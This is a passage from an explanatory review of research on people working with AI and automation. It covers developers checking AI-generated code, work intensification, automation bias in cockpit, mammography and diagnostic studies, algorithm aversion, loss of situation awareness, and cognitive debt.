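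That charge affected decisions in ways that had little to do with trust. One developer fell for the sunk cost fallacy, accepting code he had doubts about because throwing it away would waste the money he had already spent. Another sensibly applied the rule for delegating and made small corrections by hand, because explaining them to the agent would take just as long and cost money.

No two developers divided the work with AI in the same way. They most often kept the job of setting up the project and installing its packages of ready-made code, because the agent sometimes chose versions that were out of date or did not exist. Several also kept the login system or the structure of the database. These choices make sense where a mistake is easy to prevent but hard to find later. But developers did not always judge this well. One with 14 years of experience said AI was best suited to laying out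 a project's folders, then spent longer reorganising the folders it produced than others had spent creating theirs by hand.

Developers said that checking took up much of the time they had saved by generating code. Latif and colleagues did not time the checking, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. The survey suggests that many people do not check for long. Only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running the code. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or just ran it. That last group probably has to put in some of the effort later, when they have to find out why the program has stopped working.

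All but one of the 116 respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not afterwards explain. Both figures count people to whom this had happened at least once, so they do not measure how often it happens. Nearly every programmer has also accepted a subtle bug written by a colleague. It is more informative that 78.5% said they had accepted buggy AI code more than once or twice.

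People who read code carefully reported fewer of these bugs (a correlation of −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Since the same people reported both, the link may partly reflect how conscientious they are, or want to appear. The share of respondents who read every line thoroughly also jumped with experience, from about one in ten among those with up to seven years of programming to about half among those with eight or more. If other teams are similar, checking will fall mainly on senior developers, even when someone junior asked for the code.

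This observation is limited because all 14 developers came from the researchers' professional network and built the same kind of small application from scratch. Someone repairing a bank's twenty-year-old payment system might do far more of the work themselves and spend far longer checking the automated part.

### When saved time fills up with more work

When tools make work faster, a team can go home earlier or do more. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, saw employees do more at a 200-person American technology company, and described it in Harvard Business Review in 2026. Ye told Counts, in an interview for the university, that she had visited the company regularly for eight months, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

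Employees worked faster and on a wider range of tasks, often without anyone asking them to. They took on work that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. Because sending a prompt took only a moment, they did it at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also worked on several things at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code or attended a meeting.

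While doing this, people talked about momentum and being capable of more. Looking back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Workers might therefore have seemed contented in a survey about only their last task but tired in one about the last month.

Ye describes how extra effort can gradually become the expected standard, which then puts pressure on people to do still more. This resembles Cowan's account of housework. It differs from the shift in reference point that Liu and colleagues proposed, in which people come to think a single task should take less effort, because here employers come to expect more tasks in a day. If both happen together, each task gets less attention and the worker has no more free time.

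The research is still in progress and covers one company. It has no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the extra work came from AI rather than from other causes, such as a busy year or ambitious colleagues. Ye also warns that constant switching between tasks can impair judgement and increase errors. This is plausible, but interviews and observation alone cannot establish how many errors the switching caused.

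Automation does not always change the mix of people's work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which office workers with AI saved time but showed no detectable change in which tasks they did. A tool that shortens someone's emails may leave the rest of the job as it was, while employees who can use AI for anything, at a company that encourages them to experiment, have more opportunity to rearrange their work. An experiment gives better evidence of AI's effects than a study of one firm, but it can easily miss changes that take longer than the trial.

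### Work that people could not do before

Taking on more work is not necessarily a burden. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026) asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they could not do before. In 45% of the 331 responses analysed, developers said essentially that they did the same things faster. In 36.9%, they described work that had been out of reach, and in 12.4%, they described new kinds of work that existed because of AI, such as directing agents. The remaining answers named no specific task.

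Most of the work that became possible had required skills, knowledge or capacity that the developers lacked (24.2% of all responses). One developer had never had time to learn the tools for building the visible part of a web application and could now contribute to it. Another had needed colleagues who knew the database language SQL for every analysis and report. In these cases, effort has moved towards the person who wants the result, and a specialist may have one fewer request to handle. Some of the benefit was social, since people could look into a problem without bothering their boss.

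The other 12.7% could have done the work before but had never thought it worth the trouble. One developer needed to make tedious updates on websites that offered no built-in way to automate them. The updates would have taken 80 hours by hand. Writing a program to make them would have taken about 30 hours without AI, still too long to justify, but took one hour with it. The developer described this as saving 80 hours, but admitted that they would never have spent those hours on the updates. Strictly speaking, AI added an hour to the developer's workload, but the updates got done.

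People can also use the time that automation saves to do their existing work more carefully. One developer started investigating three or four approaches before choosing, instead of taking the first plausible one. Another, who found it difficult to be objective about a favourite solution, used AI to generate tests of their own hypotheses.

The survey was likely to find such stories because it asked what AI had made possible, not what it had made worse. Only 8.9% of the developers who received the invitation responded, and 89% of those analysed said AI helped them "quite a bit" or "a lot". They also worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools and gives its staff generous access to them. Three AI models sorted the answers into categories that two of the researchers had approved, and their results agreed closely with one researcher's independent sorting of a sample of 50. The percentages therefore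 summarise what these developers wrote reasonably well, but they do not measure how much Microsoft's developers gained or how good the newly possible work was.

Still, over a third of developers described something they had not been able or willing to do before, even though they could have answered that nothing much had changed. Ye saw people at her company broaden their jobs in much the same way and interpreted it as work intensification. Which description fits may depend on whether the person chose the extra work, can stop doing it, and has enough time to do it properly.

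The new work at Microsoft included a lot of checking. One developer reported that AI wrote more than 90% of the team's code and that people now acted as "a protective layer". Another spent most of the day testing and reviewing agents' output, and was looking for ways to automate that too. A third was building a tool to split very large code changes into smaller groups, because colleagues could now generate a change that touched 90 files, which someone then had to read.

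## Automation bias: accepting machine output without adequate checking

In the survey of developers in Bangladesh, 30% skimmed AI-generated code or simply ran it. Whether that was careless depends on how often the code was wrong, how much harm a bug would do and how long a proper reading would take. The same applies to the accountant who never re-adds her software's totals. If the software gets one total in a million wrong, she is right not to check, even if one of her totals turns out to be wrong.

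Trust in a machine is justified when it fits the machine's record and the stakes. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. An accountant is complacent if her software misreads one receipt in fifty and she checks only one total a month. Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The accountant shows it if she has a receipt for £80 on her desk but enters the software's figure of £30 because the software is usually right. Both happen while people are using the machine, and both are distinct from repeating its errors later without it.

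A missed fault therefore does not prove complacency or bias. To call someone complacent, an investigator has to know how often a sensible person would have looked, and after an accident it is tempting to assume that a sensible person would have looked more often than the operator did.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it against other available evidence, or in spite of that evidence. The officers of the Royal Majesty made errors of omission because they did not look for a fault when no alarm was sounding.

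### Students with an unreliable assistant

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes the best-known experiment on these errors, which she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students operated a simplified cockpit on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events over eight flights.

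Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid then missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

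Even so, students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12.

The students did not think the aid was infallible. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and this underestimate should have made them more careful. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, though this is only a correlation. The students were also undergraduates earning course credit, and missing a gauge had no consequences for anyone.

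In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second person nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. This is possibly because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas when the aid misses an event, they can notice it only if they keep watching everything themselves.

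### Attention

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They argued that the two overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency arises mainly when someone has several things to do at once. The person shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones, which is reasonable as long as the automation works. Automation bias can involve a similar lapse, and a person may even look at the reading that contradicts the machine without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment suggests that training can reduce one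 part of the problem, though her trained students still followed more than two of every six wrong instructions.

A recent eye-tracking study fits this account. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when working with the AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Sánchez treats the result as tentative because there were only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

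### Why people check better machines less

Attention is limited, but people may also stop checking because it no longer pays. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through costs 200 minutes to put right. The expected saving from one check is

*error rate × 0.8 × 200 minutes.*

A check takes 5 minutes. It saves 16 minutes on average if the machine gets 10% of its outputs wrong, but only 3.2 minutes if the machine improves until 2% are wrong, so checking is worth the time only when the error rate is above about 3.1%. Over 1,000 outputs, the totals are as follows.

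| Error rate | Policy | Errors that get through | Minutes spent on checks and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check everything | 20 | 9,000 |
| 10% | Check nothing | 100 | 20,000 |
| 2% | Check everything | 4 | 5,800 |
| 2% | Check nothing | 20 | 4,000 |

A team that checks everything when the machine's error rate is 10%, and stops checking when the rate falls to 2%, saves 5,000 minutes but lets through as many errors as before. It has used the machine's whole improvement to save time. That is sensible if an error never loses the team more than 200 minutes, but a poor choice if an occasional error loses a client or kills someone.

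A team that stops checking outputs no longer knows the error rate. If an update or a new type of document pushes it back to 10%, the time lost rises to 20,000 minutes, and the team finds out only when complaints arrive. Checks also show whether the first calculation still holds, a benefit the formula leaves out. Checking one output in twenty would take 250 minutes per 1,000 outputs and would find about four errors at the higher rate, compared with about one at the lower.

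The result also changes if the person who skips the check bears only part of the loss. Suppose that 50 of the 200 minutes fall on her and the rest on colleagues. At an error rate of 10%, a check saves her only 4 minutes and takes her 5, so she skips it, although each check would save the team 16. She may have judged the machine's reliability correctly. The marketing writer who left another part of the team to check ChatGPT's text had made a similar calculation, but in that case someone was checking it.

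Some evidence suggests that people become less vigilant as machines improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. But the effort of checking doesn't justify every failure to check. The students in Skitka's study had an aid that failed on 12 of 100 events, and they could check it by glancing at another part of the screen.

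### Checking an AI's figures

A much larger experiment helps to separate the reasons people let a machine's errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it when discussing automation bias. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each of ten screens showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to decide whether the figure was correct.

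The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves. The first three were either all correct or all wrong. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was similar (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Some of them may have noticed an error but clicked "correct" to avoid the typing, not because they believed the machine.

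People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues take this as a reason to consider attitudes when choosing reviewers. But four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures. With a machine that is right 98% of the time, this tendency to reject correct figures could easily make them the worse reviewers.

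A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Whether the first three figures were right or wrong didn't matter either. This result doesn't support the idea that people come to trust a machine because it is accurate at first, although three screens may be too few to produce that effect.

People's ability to recognise the error mattered a great deal. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% when spotting the error meant understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. More vigilance would not have helped someone who did not understand those rules. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

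### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice also affects doctors, who have more training than online volunteers and more reason to care. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. To establish the system's credibility, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

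| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures don't predict what happens in a clinic, where an AI would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and mistakes would affect patients. As Sánchez points out, the radiologists were responding to advice they believed came from an AI, and in another experiment the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general willingness to take advice.

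When a chatbot gives doctors wrong advice, it also gives reasons, which make the advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

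Doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received error-free ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gaps on the other three cases would be about twice as large.

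The doctors in this trial were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial could not test whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also could not test whether wrong advice was worse than no advice, because the comparison group had a chatbot that was always right. Part of the gap between the groups could come from good advice that only the comparison group received.

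Other studies do have an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimates. In both rounds, they assessed half of the images under time pressure.

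The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is much lower than the rates in the mammography experiment, partly because it is a share of all cases, not only those in which the advice was wrong. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because nobody repeated the task without AI. Time pressure did not make reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

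In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the influence of a number on later judgements. But they note that giving half the weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and that people usually give advice only about 30%. A strong influence is therefore a bias only if the advice deserves less weight than it gets.

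Another trial suggests that doctors can catch some errors if they know which recommendations to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw accuracy ratings for the recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. By contrast, explanations of the AI's answer sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

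All these experiments planted errors or selected cases where the AI failed, because a realistic error rate would leave too few errors to study. Their results may therefore not hold in everyday work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, whereas most of the nine used either paid online participants with no stake in the task or experts doing something unfamiliar. Expertise and a familiar task probably reduce automation bias, but the mammography experiment shows that they do not always prevent it.

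*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a real-world trial that looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classification program could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. Large-scale copying should have made the notes distinguishable, but the program might have missed a few wrong diagnoses accepted among many right ones.

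The largest trial of AI in breast screening points to a net benefit. It assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard reading. With AI, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work, and no more cancers came to light between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76, according to Sánchez). Radiologists may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI did, but radiologists and AI together found more. Skitka's study of students showed the same pattern on a small scale.

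### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct machine output. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for preferring one's own or another person's judgement even though the machine's is better. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information.

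Kahn and colleagues measured both errors in the same task. They showed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point pictures of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the comparison group switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

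The researchers suggest that the cadets' military education and exposure to AI helped. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answers. Unlike the public, though, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%), whether it was a human or an AI.

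People can waste most of a machine's ability by failing to use its good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have written poor prompts, but the trial did not test these explanations.

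Ignoring a machine can also be the right response to its record. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false. If a nurse has seen seven false alarms for every real one and finishes what she is doing before she responds, that doesn't make her averse to algorithms. The program also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so staff couldn't rely on the absence of an alert either.

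People may accept too much or too little machine output, depending partly on what they have seen the machine do. Beck and colleagues cite experiments in which people turned against an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall. Other research they cite found that people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In their own study, they found no such effect for the first three screens, so this does not always happen.

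Self-confidence, by contrast, reduces reliance on automation. The pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. This protects people from bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in some studies and reduced it in others.

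Counting a user's errors can give the wrong impression of whether she is more inclined to reject good advice or accept bad advice. Suppose a machine is right 98% of the time, and its user rejects 5% of its good advice and accepts 60% of its bad advice. In 1,000 cases, she will reject good advice 49 times and accept bad advice 12 times. These totals make her look sceptical, even though she catches only 8 of the machine's 20 mistakes.

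## Losing understanding of work one still supervises

When the volunteers who checked companies' emissions figures missed errors, the trouble was often a lack of comprehension rather than of vigilance.

Suppose Priya does the payroll for a bakery, using a program that works out overtime. If she understands the program, she can explain to a baker why his pay fell by £40, and predict how the program will treat a shift that runs past midnight into a public holiday. She can also trace a wrong payslip to the rule behind it, and change that rule when the bakery changes its contracts. People can often do only some of these things. Priya might predict the program's results correctly from long experience but be unable to say how it reaches them.

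Understanding a program also takes more than skill at the task it performs. Priya may work out overtime on paper faster than anyone and still not know what the program does at midnight. A clear explanation might convince her that she understands the program even if she doesn't, so a better test is whether she can predict next week's payslips.

### Losing track of what the machine is doing

Priya can delay payroll while she reads the manual, but a pilot has to know what the aircraft is doing now. Even someone who understands autopilots thoroughly may not know this. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which covers what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

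In a set of slides, Endsley, a leading researcher on automation, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into difficulty detecting that a system has failed and difficulty working out what state it is in. Her examples of trouble with automation include an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a normal approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is less than 900 feet per minute. If this explanation is right, the crew knew the difference between an angle and a rate, as any airline pilot does, but did not realise which one the autopilot was using.

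In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) investigated why people lose situation awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

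People might lose awareness because they stop paying attention, because the machine changes the feedback they get, or because they switch from working things out to receiving results. Endsley and Kiris judged the last cause the most likely. Similarly, a car passenger who has ridden to a friend's house ten times may be unable to find it alone, even if they looked out of the window all the way. If Endsley and Kiris are right, telling operators to watch more closely will not help much.

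### The trade-off between routine work and failures

It would also follow that people cope worse with a failure the more the machine has been doing for them. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe how they had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

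For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of the machine by how much each one automated, ranked people's results with each version, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the results always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means they always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
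| Performance while the machine worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the machine failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance in routine operation and worsened it after a failure. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared machines that only gathered and analysed information with machines that also chose or carried out an action. In those experiments, the degree of automation correlated at +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. If an electronic chart shows a ship beside its planned track, the officer still has to pick a heading, which requires thinking about where the ship is. If an autopilot picks the heading, the officer can stop thinking about the ship's position.

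Only two of those six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is uncertain. The averages also don't show that the experiments disagreed. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, four found no effect and two found that more automation improved it. The method accounted for whether a difference was statistically significant but not for its size.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. The 2014 analysis found no safe setting, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. It advised leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over.

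### A test in a nuclear control room

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and most of the rest used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews ran test procedures on a pressure-relief system, by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. At some point a valve failed to close.

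Crews with more automation handled the valve no worse than the others and scored higher on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied that their model predicts what happens when the automation itself fails, for example by suggesting a wrong step, whereas in the simulator the valve failed and the procedure system kept working. A working procedure system may well make a fault easier to manage. They also pointed out that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

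They also object that the study had eight crews in each condition, too few to rule out a real difference, and that it did not measure routine performance. They add that the crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

The objection about the valve is a good reason to reject the claim that this study refutes the lumberjack model. But plant designers also want to know whether automated procedures make crews worse at handling plant faults, and the study found no sign of that. In their earlier reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot deduce from laboratory data how people will perform in a complex one. If so, one simulator study can't settle the matter for other plants either. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis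 included few real operators, and they call the evidence from complex simulations ambiguous.

### Programmers and the code they have just produced

Recent studies of AI and programming usually ask people about work they have just finished, rather than waiting for the machine to fail. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) gave 69 students, researchers and professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes each. Participants could use any AI tool for one task and none for the other. The professionals, for example, wrote a program to manage a list of gifts and added features to the game Snake. After each task, participants gave written answers to technical questions that OpenAI's o1 model had generated about their code.

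With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median share of correct answers was 87.5%, compared with 100% without AI.

That is a small loss for a large gain, and the two sets of answers are hard to compare. Someone who can answer seven-eighths of the questions about a nearly complete program may understand more code in total than someone who can answer every question about half a program. But at least half of the participants got full marks without AI, which suggests the questions were too easy to distinguish between people who understood their code well. Harder questions might have shown a wider gap.

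Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, avoided the problem of unequal programs by using tasks small enough for everyone to finish. Their 35 participants wrote one short piece of code by hand, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each piece, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and gave participants a surprise test of finding them. Participants had never seen the code for the third task before the test.

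| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had written with AI less well than code they had written by hand, but much better than code written by a stranger. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood less. Some of the advantage of writing by hand came from memory, since participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in it, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. It is unknown whether that advantage would last after six months of working on something else.

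The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. It never got one of the three tasks right at the first attempt when given only the description. Participants had to work out what was wrong, and several thought that making mistakes earlier had helped them find the planted faults. With a stronger model, they would not have had to do this work and might have learned less about the code.

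Participants could judge only roughly how well they understood the code. Those who rated their understanding higher before the test found faults faster. But 18 of the 33 people with usable ratings said they understood both pieces equally well, and three said they understood the AI-assisted code better. One participant said that code written by people was easier to follow and gave the unseen code as an example, but AI had generated that code too.

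Tools that do more of the work may leave people with less understanding of it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Oertel et al., 2026), 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those with the agent scored substantially lower when asked what was in their own code and what it was for. By contrast, *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), which studied changes to existing code, found no significant difference in comprehension between working with GitHub Copilot (48%) and without it (52%), although participants got more done with it. The study had only 15 participants, who all did the two conditions in the same order. Participants who actively verified the code understood it better than those who just accepted it.

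AI can also improve comprehension when a tool is designed to explain. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that places short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers using Ivie answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using an ordinary chatbot in their code editor.

### Cognitive debt

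In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because a team works faster at first but has more work to do later. The term "cognitive debt" extends the comparison to understanding. Oertel and colleagues quote a working definition of it as the gap between how well a person or team understands their software and how well they need to understand it for current or future work.

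Some researchers also use the term for a decline in people's thinking skills, which is a different problem. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, applies it to a team's shared understanding. Suppose three programmers maintain the bakery's payroll program. If each wrote a third of it by hand, each part has someone who understands it, though the team is in trouble if one of them leaves. If an agent wrote all of it, there may be parts that nobody has ever understood, and the team may not find out until something breaks.

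Losing some understanding of code can be worth the time AI saves. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, writing a piece of code took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with AI. Searching it for faults later took about half a minute longer if AI had helped to write it. If only time mattered, a programmer would have to go back to the code about 20 times to lose the ten minutes saved. But participants also missed more of the faults in the AI-assisted code, and a single missed fault can waste far more than ten minutes. In a large program, where one part depends on hundreds of others, the time needed to recover lost understanding might grow much faster than it did in these exercises.

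People can easily lose understanding of work they supervise without noticing. Oertel and colleagues checked whether participants spent the time AI saved on testing, and found no obvious difference: 27 ran the supplied tests when they had AI, and 25 when they did not. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One participant said, "Tests pass, zap, done," and added that it was a problem for their future self.

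Unlike a financial debt, this debt never has to be repaid if the code never needs changing. AI can also help repay it. Six participants said they already asked it to explain code, including in some cases code it had generated.

### Ready-made answers

People may also learn less about a subject when they read an AI's summary of it. Wharton Human-AI Research's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026) describes experiments by Shiri Melumad, a Wharton marketing professor. In one, participants learned about a subject with either ChatGPT or a Google search and then wrote advice on it. Independent judges found the ChatGPT group's advice less persuasive, even when both groups had seen the same facts.

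Melumad's explanation is close to that of Endsley and Kiris. People who search the web gain deeper knowledge because they have to choose sources, compare them and put the results together, which people who read a summary don't have to do.

Keeping the facts the same rules out worse information from ChatGPT as the explanation. But persuasive writing measures understanding only indirectly. The ChatGPT group may have understood the subject equally well but cared less about the advice, or they may have spent less time on the subject. If time is the reason, a reader who used the time saved to ask ChatGPT more questions might learn as much as one who searched.

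### Why anyone needs to understand a machine's work

People who worry about lost comprehension usually assume that somebody ought to understand what a machine produces. They have three independent reasons:

1. Machines make errors, and catching them takes understanding.
2. Somebody has to answer for the result, and cannot do so without understanding it.
3. In some activities, understanding is what people wanted in the first place.

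The strength of the argument from errors depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose Priya would need three eight-hour days to learn how the payroll program works, and each mistake she then prevented would save her an hour. She would have to prevent 24 mistakes to recover the time. If the program makes two a year, that would take at least 12 years, so learning it isn't worthwhile. But the three days would be well spent if one mistake could underpay 40 bakers for months.

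People can also catch some errors without understanding how they arose. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have noticed that something was wrong by comparing the readings of two receivers, without knowing how either worked. They would have needed more knowledge to decide which reading was right.

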